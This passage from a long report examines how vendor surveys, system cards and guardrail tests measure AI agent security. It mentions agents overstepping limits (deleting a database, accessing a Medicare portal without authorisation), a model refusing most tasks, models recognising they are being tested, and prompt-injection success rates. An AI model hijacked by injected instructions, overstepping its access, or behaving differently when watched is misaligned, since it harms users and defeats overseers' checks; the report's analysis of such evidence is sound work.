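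A single wrong answer can distort an estimate based on an average, as Florêncio and Herley described. Gravitee estimates that large firms in the United States and Britain run 3 million agents. According to Shadow AI Watch, Gravitee also found that the average organisation has 37. If the total came from multiplying an average by the number of firms, one respondent among 750 who wrongly reported 10,000 agents would raise the average to about 50 and the total by more than a third. The same error would hardly change the median, which is the middle value when all the answers are in order.

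### How the 88% figure spread

Within six weeks, Gravitee dropped the most important qualification from its figure. The original announcement referred to firms that had "experienced or suspected" an incident. In March 2026, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) said that over 80% of organisations in every major industry "admit to AI-related data leaks". A firm that suspects an incident has not admitted to a leak, and an incident may not involve a leak.

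In April, VentureBeat credited Gravitee but also failed to mention that the figure included suspected incidents, writing that 88% had "reported AI agent security incidents". OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats* reproduced the passage. VentureBeat describes a sample of 919 executives and practitioners, while Gravitee's announcement refers to 750 technology executives. Shadow AI Watch says these groups were surveyed separately. It also advises readers to treat the results as directional rather than precise because a vendor commissioned them.

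Other articles changed the source of the figure:

- Claw Times described Gravitee's survey correctly at first, then listed the 88% among "headline figures from VentureBeat". VentureBeat's own survey two months later found confirmed incidents at 18% of companies.
- Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026) placed it directly under a summary of a Cisco report, where readers could easily take it for Cisco's.
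- *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* listed it in a table of findings by Akeyless, another security vendor.
- No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* made the reverse mistake and attributed VentureBeat's 54% to Gravitee.

A buyer who read several of these articles could reasonably think that VentureBeat, Cisco and Akeyless had each confirmed Gravitee's result. A second survey did find almost the same rate. Enterprise DNA reported in the summer that AvePoint, which sells data management software, had surveyed 750 IT leaders and found that 88.4% had experienced an agent-related breach, and it told readers that any business using agents had almost certainly had an incident already. The match may be a coincidence, since Gravitee's figure includes suspected incidents and AvePoint's apparently does not. IRONSCALES, an email security company, added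 another high figure in October with *77% of Organizations Experienced Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents in the Past Year* (2026).

Combining surveys can hide these differences. Stojan cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note that combines several vendor-sponsored surveys with different methods, and warns readers to treat its findings with caution. The note is labeled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

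### The MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware

A university's name can make a vendor's figure more persuasive. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, a vendor. The paper is about AI in general rather than agents, but it shows how a weak method can produce a precise percentage.

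The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, rather than looking for signs of AI in each attack. LockBit alone contributed 815 attacks. Under this method, all 815 would count as AI attacks even if one member of LockBit had used a chatbot only once, to polish an email.

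The evidence for the labels was also weak. For four of the eight groups, the paper cites advisories by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many ransomware groups, objected that those advisories never mentioned AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the paper cites an article with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its headline, yet the paper counts 314 Akira attacks from 2024. The label may be better supported for FunkSec, since the vendor Check Point had published research on that group's use of AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks.

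The total of 2,811 is also suspicious because it is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures in another of the paper's tables, which lists yearly attacks by ten groups. The total appears to leave out every other ransomware group. If so, 80.83% is the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten. The paper calls all ten groups "AI-associated", so the same method could have given a share of 100%.

Each retelling of the result overstated the evidence. The body of the paper attributes 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which doesn't show whether they used it in a given attack. Its subtitle calls 80% of attacks "AI-Driven". An MIT Sloan blog post later in the year was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, and other outlets repeated the claim.

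TechRadar (2025) reported that Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense". Critics also noted that it discussed malware that had been inactive for years. It gives WannaCry, which spread in 2017 through a known Windows flaw, as an example of an "AI-powered" attack.

MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title. According to Techzine, Siegel said that a revised version was on the way and that the aim had been to draw attention to attackers' growing use of AI and help companies prepare. The paper could have served that worthwhile aim without giving a percentage.

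The paper's title page listed two authors as Safe Security employees. Critics alleged that the paper failed to disclose further ties. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk and cites a Safe Security blog post about the company's own product. Readers needed to know about the ties to judge the result, though none of this proves that money influenced it.

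The withdrawal does not show that ransomware groups avoid AI. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, said that companies investigating attacks still mostly find stolen credentials and unpatched devices. These findings are good evidence about which defences to fix first, but weaker evidence about how much attackers use AI, because a chatbot that helped write a phishing email would leave little trace in the victim's records.

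### What other records show

Public records contain far fewer incidents than the surveys imply. Gravitee's figures of 3 million agents and 37 per organisation suggest that about 81,000 large firms in the United States and Britain have agents. If 88% of them had an incident in one year, that would be about 71,000 firms. By comparison, the Agent Incident Registry has 487 records, which cover several years and include demonstrations. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

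Surveys and public catalogues could both be accurate. Companies rarely publicise their mistakes, and most of the incidents in surveys may be too small for anyone outside to notice. Public catalogues mostly contain dramatic events at companies that disclose them, so they greatly undercount ordinary ones. The catalogues are better for learning what goes wrong than how often, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

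Survey statistics can also enter incident databases. The OECD's incident monitor includes *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), an entry based on an industry report that 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data. According to the entry, the article behind it does not report a specific incident. Anyone counting entries would still count this one alongside the deletion of Summer Yue's emails.

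Studies of investigated breaches start from confirmed events. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, and 13% reported one involving their AI models or applications. This suggests AI was a minority cause even among breached companies. But IBM also sells security products, and its study predates much of the growth in agents and leaves out errors that never became data breaches, such as a deleted database.

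Government surveys usually have better samples than vendors' surveys. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* used a random sample and found that 43% of businesses, and 74% of large ones, had identified a cyber breach or attack of any kind in a year. Most of these were phishing attempts, many of which presumably failed. Gravitee's figure for agent incidents alone, 88%, is higher than either, but the two surveys are hard to compare because Gravitee ran its survey about a year later and its figure can include agents' own mistakes, which are not attacks. The British survey did not count agent incidents separately, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Like the vendors' surveys, it also depends on what companies notice.

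A few serious incidents are well documented. Pogorelec reports that in June 2026 an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare statistics portal, including non-public files. It is not thought to have reached personal medical information. In the Trellix survey, an event like that would count the same as an agent opening the wrong spreadsheet.

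### What a vendor survey can still show

Vendor surveys are more useful for comparing answers from the same people than for estimating how common incidents are. In the survey that Zorz described, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A biased sample could raise or lower both figures, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. EMA's survey also found a gap, which suggests that many companies feel safer than their controls justify. Of its respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access.

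Results that do not help the sponsor also deserve more trust, such as Trellix's finding that people cause most insider incidents and NeuralTrust's low incident rate. VentureBeat found that companies rated their agent security tools 4.2 out of 5 on average, even though most relied on controls from AI developers and cloud companies. Specialist vendors hoping to replace those controls would have preferred a lower score, though satisfaction is not evidence that the controls work.

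Repeated surveys can show change if the question and the recruitment stay the same. Gravitee reported that the share of leaders who felt very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47% in April 2026 to 29% in November, while the share of agents that companies monitored and secured rose only from 56% to 57%. The drop in confidence may be real, or different people may have answered. Interviewing the same companies each time would show which explanation is right.

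Some vendors also hold data that does not depend on anyone's memory. Salt Security detected components of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, in 21.6% of its customers' systems in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. Its customers are not typical of all companies, but Salt observed these components directly. A vendor could similarly publish the number of confirmed agent incidents among its customers and the number of agents it was monitoring.

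A survey question can be worth asking inside a company even if the survey's results are doubtful. Only 6% of the leaders in Gravitee's November survey said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The true share may be different, but a company can check whether it could do this by timing how long it takes to revoke a harmless agent's access.

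## What sellers publish about how safe their agents and tools are

Companies that sell agents and security tools can attack their own products thousands of times and count the failures, which gives better evidence than surveys that depend on what buyers notice and remember. A few developers publish such counts in documents of 200 pages or more, but most publish very little.

### What the developers of 30 agents disclosed

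Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. They found 95 candidates by querying language models and kept those that met conditions on autonomy, prominence and availability. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself and change things on a computer. It also had to attract wide interest, such as 10,000 searches, or come from a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. People without programming skills had to be able to use it for general tasks, which excluded agents that only write code. The final 30 were 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business processes.

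Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, from websites, documentation and published papers. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which helped keep the entries consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers wrote "None" only if they could confirm that something did not exist, and "None found" if they found no public information about it. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes but received substantive comments on only four agents.

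Eight of the fields concerned safety, including guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The missing share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the project's website, the AI Agent Index, 13 of the agents have very high autonomy, and only those four come with published safety tests of the agent itself.

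These counts measure disclosure, not safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and that information included reported security problems. An agent with empty fields could have excellent undisclosed safeguards or no safeguards.

Staufer and colleagues see signs of a weak form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish reassuring principles but are selective about the evidence. They note that developers reported capability benchmarks, standard tests of how well an agent completes tasks, for nine of 30 agents, often without safety results. But nine is a small share, and many developers seem to describe their agents' features without publishing any measurements. The charge of selectivity therefore best fits those that publish performance scores but leave out safety scores.

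### Tests and certificates that cover something else

Most of the indexed agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so companies selling agents can often point to the model developer's safety tests. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with information about the model and disclose little or nothing about the agent's own safety.

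Tests of the model are relevant, since an agent is safer if its model rarely follows hidden instructions. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. If the token at PocketOS had not allowed deletion, the agent could not have used it to delete the database, but the model's test scores would have been the same. A company can also make an agent safer than its model by restricting what the agent can reach.

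A data-security certificate covers even less of what an agent does. HubSpot sells Breeze, a platform that businesses use to build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze had passed compliance checks such as SOC 2, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. An outside firm had also tried to break into the system, which is called a penetration test, but HubSpot had not published the method or results. These checks can show whether outsiders can get into HubSpot's systems, but not how often a Breeze agent would follow hidden instructions in a customer's message and use its own valid permissions to send data out.

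HubSpot's statements about certificates can be accurate and still give a buyer the wrong impression. Breeze has useful controls, since it mostly works with a company's internal data and tools and requires approval for actions by default. But customers can set agents to run without approval, and a certificate for the platform can't cover every choice they make. Certificates are also much more common than test results. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for all but five of the agents, but internal safety results for only five.

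A seller may also publish safety research instead of test results for its product. Perplexity had published work on reducing prompt injection, but the index found no safety test results for Comet, its browser agent. A buyer could learn from the research that the company takes the problem seriously, but not how often attacks on Comet succeed.

### How to read a published attack rate

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 reported large gains in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* highlighted a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Both results are good, but the headline covers only the browser result.

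The measured attack success rate of zero is also uncertain. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. But nobody can randomly sample future attacks, and attackers will concentrate on whatever works.

How often the attack succeeds can depend heavily on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. The attack never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but it often did when the agent operated a computer through its screen. The table also includes figures that Anthropic published for browser use with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5.

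| Model | Task | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browsing | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5 | Browsing | 100 per environment | Old | 7.6% of attacks |
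| Opus 4.5 | Browsing | 100 per environment | Improved | 1.4% of attacks |

A company could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, 17.8% or 78.6% for Opus 4.6. The single-attempt figure, 17.8%, helps estimate the danger from an attacker who tries once, but real attackers can often try again easily. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 98% of attackers would succeed within 20 attempts. The actual rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

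Safeguards are the filters and checks that a developer adds around a model. The old safeguards for Opus 4.5 stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five. Anthropic published the weak result for the old safeguards when it had better ones to announce. With Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. The tests differ too much to show which safeguards were better, but a buyer's idea of how much safeguards help could depend heavily on which result they saw.

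Readers also need to know what a percentage is a share of. The Opus 4.5 rates are shares of individual attacks. Suppose a tester makes 100 attacks in each of 20 environments, and 28 of the 2,000 succeed. That is 1.4% of attacks, but the share of environments where an attack succeeded could be anywhere from 5%, if all 28 happened in one environment, to 100%, if at least one happened in each.

The product a buyer uses may also differ from the one the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the prompt injection tests included a fallback in which an earlier model, Opus 4.8, can answer when a filter blocks a request. Including it in the tests is sensible because customers using Anthropic's products will have the same fallback. But a company that builds its own agent on Fable 5.1 needs to know which of these protections it will get.

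The same card describes two layers of defence. One scans material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that an attack would have to defeat both. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% will get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% will.

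A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that does very little. Reco, a security vendor, gave Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 almost identical safety scores after attacking both. Fable 5 returned nothing in 61% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained its refusals. An agent that returns nothing is safe from hijacking but leaves the user's work undone. A developer could address this by publishing both the share of attacks its agent resists and the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

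Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that in 43% of transcripts the model's internal states represented the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits covered behaviour in general, so readers can't use the 43% figure to correct a prompt injection rate, but it is still a reason to compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use.

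System cards do contain information that a sales department would probably leave out, and buyers can learn much more from it than from a single perfect score. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 86% of harmful computer tasks, while Opus 5 refused 94%. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

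### Why developers publish so little

Developers can reasonably withhold some details of their safety tests. Publishing successful attacks in full would help other attackers, especially before the developer has fixed the weakness. But a developer can publish a success rate, the number of attempts and the kind of task without publishing the attacks. Companies may also share results privately with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the AI Agent Index would not have recorded those results.

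Companies that sell platforms for building agents don't know which agents their customers will build or what data those agents will use, so no single attack rate could describe them all. They could still test a few typical agents, such as one that answers customers' emails, and publish the settings they used.

Sellers also have a commercial reason to withhold safety results. A developer that publishes a 57.1% attack rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's agent is easier to attack. Buyers could treat silence as a bad sign, but that works best when every seller could take the same test. Gray Swan's benchmark could become that test. It has 37 scenarios drawn from public competitions, and Gray Swan created it with AI developers and a British and an American government body.

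Many developers may have no good results to publish because they lack the time or the methods to produce them. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had worked on agent products and tried to reduce their risks. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and the controls they had used.

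The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned whether people would adopt it, and 12 mentioned serious failures after release. Eleven mentioned regulation and nine mentioned business objectives. They paid less attention to broader effects such as job losses and users' privacy. Commercial success and safety often align, since an agent that gives wrong answers about credit cards can harm customers and drive them away. They are more likely to conflict when the harm is distant or falls on someone else. One developer put off dealing with the risk of an agent exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

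Developers also have to weigh safeguards against other work. Twenty-two of the 35 developers described the engineering effort safeguards require, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. One said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their own job. That makes a safety claim about the whole agent harder to support, because the person who knows one component well may know little about the rest.

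Ten developers had trouble assessing risks at all. One who worked on a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, partly because many controls themselves use language models. Another developer had added a disclaimer about possible mistakes and called it "a crappy solution". A company could list that disclaimer among its safeguards without buyers knowing the developer's opinion of it.

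The study covers only one company, and all the interviewees had experience addressing risks, so developers elsewhere may think about safety less. Lee and colleagues counted the topics that came up in open interviews, so the 13 developers who did not mention engineering costs may have faced them too. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews worked for IBM, but they developed the themes with colleagues from outside the company. The interviews also give some reason for optimism about customers' influence. One developer prioritised keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always asked about it.

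### How a 99% detection rate can produce mostly false alarms

Security vendors have more reason to publish percentages, since a number makes a protection claim easier to sell. They most often publish the detection rate, the share of attacks a product catches. A buyer also needs to know the false alarm rate, the share of harmless messages the product wrongly flags, and roughly how common attacks are.

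Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. A company's agents read a million messages, of which 100 contain attacks. The filter catches 99 of the attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about one in 100, are real.

If someone spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all will take about 337 hours, or more than eight working weeks. People who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false may also stop checking carefully and approve the real attack. Automatically blocking flagged messages avoids the checking but interrupts the agent. If the agent reads 20 harmless messages per task, the filter will interrupt about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99^20, if the errors are independent).

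For this company, reducing false alarms is more useful than raising the detection rate. A perfect detection rate would catch one more attack. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, but still only one alarm in 11 would be an actual attack. For half the alarms to be actual attacks, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

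Accuracy, the share of all messages that a product classifies correctly, is even less helpful when attacks are rare. The filter is 99% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 attacks.

The filter could still be worth using, since one successful attack could cost more than eight weeks of checking. A company can also use it only where mistakes would be expensive, such as before an agent sends money. But the company can't sensibly decide this if the vendor gives only the 99% detection rate.

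### How the test changes the result

In April 2026, a company in Beijing published a comparison of its own filter, DKnownAI Guard, with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DKnownAI Guard had the highest detection rate of the four, 96.5%, and correctly allowed the largest share of harmless messages, 90.4%. Publishing both figures was better than publishing the detection rate alone, because readers can work out that the filter wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless messages. At that rate, the million messages in the example would produce about 96,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

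The filter might do better than that in an office because of how the company built its test. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* used 1,018 messages from eight public datasets, whose creators had labelled all of the messages malicious or harmful. People relabelled them for the comparison, so the "harmless" ones were apparently messages that someone had previously considered dangerous. Ordinary emails about invoices and meetings should be easier to recognise as harmless. Relabelling can also affect the ranking, because each changed label can turn one product's mistake into a correct answer.

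A filter's alarms can look far more reliable in a test than they will be in use if attacks make up a larger share of the test messages. If half of 1,000 test messages are attacks, the filter in the earlier example will raise 495 correct alarms and five false ones. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of the filter's alarms were correct, but for a customer with 100 attacks in a million messages, about 1% of alarms would be correct.

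A filter's detection rate also depends on which attacks are in the test. Suppose a filter catches 99% of familiar attacks and 60% of new ones. If 90% of the test attacks are familiar, its detection rate is 95%. If half are new, the rate falls to just under 80%. A vendor that trained its filter on public examples will do best on a test made of similar examples. Outside agent security, the FTC has brought cases over detection claims against Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text.

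Most filters give each message a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. A strict setting might catch 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%, while a lenient one catches 90% with a rate of 0.1%. If a vendor advertised "99% detection" and "0.1% false alarms", both figures would be accurate, but they would come from different settings, so no customer could get both at once.

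The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Anthropic describes this trade-off for the filters that stop people from misusing its models. It chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the filters would block more harmless requests. Stricter filters make sense when a missed request could help someone carry out a serious attack, but they would be irritating in an agent that sorts newsletters.

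Vendors that run their own comparisons have further advantages. They know how to set up their own product well and may use a competitor's standard settings. They also decide whether to publish the results. If four products are equally good and chance decides the winner of each test, a vendor that runs four tests has a 68% chance of winning at least one, and it can publish only a test it won. Nothing suggests that Li and colleagues did this, but readers of any vendor's comparison need to know how many tests the vendor ran.

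### Who was behind the tests of 2026

Outside testers can remove some of these advantages, but sellers are often involved in their work too. NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, published two papers on AI security with F5, AWS and Microsoft. IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reported in March that the three companies had supported a paper arguing that many business AI systems fail basic tests of their guardrails. All three sell products that could benefit from that conclusion.

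The three companies also helped write advice for buyers. NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* names five of their employees as contributors and focuses on controls outside the model, which the companies sell. F5 publishes the paper on its website beside an invitation to meet its executives at a Gartner conference. The advice is still good. It tells buyers to ask vendors for their test methods, the limits of what they tested, and their false alarm rates over a meaningful period of real use. It also tells buyers to demand independent testing, a service NSS Labs sells.

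NSS Labs has also announced its own method for testing AI protection products. It covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks and the security of agents' tools, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Many of these could be rewordings of the same few attacks, so a large number of variations doesn't necessarily make the test broad. It is more useful that the method also covers performance and how accurately products enforce policies, because a product should then not be able to get a good result just by blocking everything.

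News coverage can also misrepresent independent assessments. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported that only 11% of 100 agents "survive a single hostile document". The underlying assessment, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored each agent on how many ways attackers could reach it, how much damage it could do, and what defences it had. The 11% were the agents that had strong defences but also many ways in. An agent with strong defences and few ways in would not be counted, although it should be safer. Tech Times called the assessment independent but did not say who had paid for it.

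There is little public evidence on whether protection products work as well as their sellers claim. The clearest measurements come from developers, and they show that a safeguard can help a great deal and still leave many attacks successful. With safeguards on, attackers got through to Opus 4.6 in more than half of cases after 200 attempts.

Independent testers have evaluated older kinds of security products for decades, but their rules can still hide failures. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026) examined whether conventional security products could stop attackers from hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs. To earn a certificate, a product had to stop or detect at least two-thirds of the attacks with no false alarms. Very few passed, and AV-Comparatives published only their names. It gave the other vendors private feedback, which helps them improve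 and probably makes vendors more willing to take part. But if a product isn't on the list, buyers can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

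## How buyers judge the safety of agents and security tools

Most companies rely on other people's evidence when they choose a security product. For Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), the consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people about how organisations buy these products and how well the products work. About half were chief information security officers (CISOs), and the rest included vendors, testing companies, regulators and company chairs. The interviews predate the market for AI agents, but buyers of agents and agent security tools see much the same kinds of evidence.

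Hubback chose interviewees for their expertise and tried to balance their roles, rather than sampling at random. The founder of SINET, a security industry network, helped set up many of the interviews. Garrison, a vendor that sells to high-security government organisations, paid for Hubback's time and helped with the analysis, though Hubback kept editorial control.

### How a product reaches the shortlist

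According to the interviews, a purchase usually began with an attack on the buyer's company or another one, a new business project, or a change in technology. Vendors have little influence over most of these, but they can make sure buyers hear about attacks on other companies.

A buyer researching agents may find Stojan's November 2026 article on VentureBeat's site. The page has the slogan "The Independent Voice on AI" at the top and the label "Contributor Content" further down. The article uses figures from Arkose Labs and Check Point, which both sell security products. It names both companies, so a careful reader can see where the evidence came from.

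Vendors also publish their own accounts of independent research. VentureBeat's survey found a link between shared credentials and incidents, but VentureBeat cautioned that this didn't prove causation. Within days, the vendor Aona AI published a post about the survey, Anaya (2026), *54% of Enterprises Have Had an AI Agent Incident*, whose title continues "The Root Cause Is Identity". One section explains how Aona's product addresses the problem. The byline gives Anaya's job as "Growth & Marketing Agent", so it is unclear whether a person wrote the post.

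Buyers also ask their peers for advice, which more than half of the CISOs mentioned without prompting. Peers usually earn nothing from the sale, and they know whether a product was hard to install or raised constant false alarms. They are less likely to know whether it stops attacks. One technology chief guessed that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% look into it to some extent, and 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed. If the guess is right, a buyer who asks ten randomly chosen peers has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of finding at least one that tested the product fully.

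Buyers can learn more from peers by asking what they used a product for. Shread (2022), in *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results*, reports that an audience member at a conference panel said their peer network did this instead of exchanging general opinions. A company whose agents only read documents could then give less weight to praise from a company whose agents send payments.

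Analysts' rankings can also put a product on the shortlist. The best known is Gartner's Magic Quadrant, which rates vendors on their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". This can help a buyer who worries that a startup will fail, but neither criterion measures the share of attacks a product stops. Buyers may read more into a recommendation than the analyst intended. One CISO told Hubback that if a vendor had a good reputation, or an analyst or peer recommended it, "then we assume the quality is OK".

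Resellers and the consultants who install systems could test products on behalf of many customers. Hubback found that the larger ones had the skills to do this but little incentive to, because customers were satisfied with industry-standard products. Customers may therefore never consider a new product that works better.

### What buyers check before they sign

Private companies mostly evaluated shortlisted products on paper, comparing features, compatibility, compliance and price. Much of that information comes from the vendor. Even outside assessors relied mostly on questionnaires and seldom inspected the product. A questionnaire gives the buyer a written record of the vendor's promises, but the questions have to be precise. For example, a vendor whose filter misses most attacks can truthfully answer yes to "Does your product protect against prompt injection?"

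About 35% of the CISOs mentioned certificates or standards without prompting, and about 20% mentioned penetration tests. Others may have used certificates or tests without mentioning them, so these figures are not reliable estimates of how common each practice was. Only a couple of the CISOs spent more than $10,000 on each penetration test. A telecommunications CISO whose company tested products in its own laboratories said each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

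Besides cost, limited time and weak incentives discourage buyers from testing products thoroughly. Hubback cites a survey in which CISOs said they spent less time choosing technology than on any other part of their job. A banking CISO said regulators would be satisfied "if you buy the industry standard products", which leaves little reason to spend months on testing. High-security government organisations did inspect and test products in depth. They could take longer because they faced less commercial pressure.

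A trial gives the buyer first-hand evidence of how a product performs, but only under the trial's conditions. Grace Cassy, who co-founded an accelerator for security startups, told the 2022 panel that a product that works in a test environment may not work in another. Summer Yue had this problem with OpenClaw, because the test inbox was much smaller than the real one. A realistic trial of an agent would use a full-size copy of the company's data and give the agent no access to the live version.

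### Whether 90% of buyers were disappointed

According to Debate Security's own 2020 account of Hubback's study, 90% of all interviewees thought that security technology had an efficacy problem, which helped attackers succeed. The study became known for a different claim. Hubback told the panel that 90% of interviewees said the products they were buying did not deliver what vendors claimed, and Shread reported in 2022 that roughly nine in ten buyers of security products were getting less protection than sellers had promised.

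Only about half of those interviewees were CISOs, and some of the others sold security products. If there were 100 interviewees and 50 were CISOs, anywhere from none to all of the ten who saw no problem could have been CISOs, so between 80% and 100% of the CISOs saw a problem, which is high either way. The change in what people had agreed to matters more, because a CISO can think that security technology in general has an efficacy problem and still be happy with the products their own company bought.

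Other evidence supports the complaint about exaggeration. Hubback reports that almost no CISOs were satisfied with their relationships with vendors. In a 2019 McKinsey survey about online software, more than 70% of respondents said uninformed or misleading claims about security had left them dissatisfied. But these are all opinions. Hubback did not test any products, so the study cannot show how far they fell short of their sellers' promises.

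After the open questions, Hubback suggested to interviewees that the underlying problem was economic, because buyers could not evaluate what vendors sold them. Everyone who had seen a problem with the technology agreed. People often agree with an interviewer who offers a plausible explanation, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the study's explanation than if they had raised it unprompted.

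None of the interviewees used a common definition of efficacy, and many had to stop and think when Hubback asked how they evaluated it. Debate Security proposed a definition with four parts. Capability is how well a properly installed product does its security job. Practicality is how easily an organisation can install, run and maintain it. Quality is how well the vendor designed and built the product to avoid weaknesses of its own. Provenance is the risk that comes from the vendor and its suppliers.

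This definition is useful for agent security because vendors often advertise only capability, and buyers can't learn about a tool's other problems from its detection rate. A filter against prompt injection might catch 99% of attacks but raise so many false alarms that staff switch it off, which is a failure of practicality. It might also have a flaw that lets attackers read every message it scans, or it might send those messages to another company's model for analysis.

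### Whether certificates win customers

Under the Common Criteria scheme, a vendor describes a product's security features and pays a laboratory to check them. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) asked organisations about the scheme. About 60 respondents whose organisations make technology products answered the questions about obstacles. Of these, 37% strongly agreed that certification did not seem to be a key factor in commercial customers' purchases, but about 61% disagreed that it added no benefit to their products.

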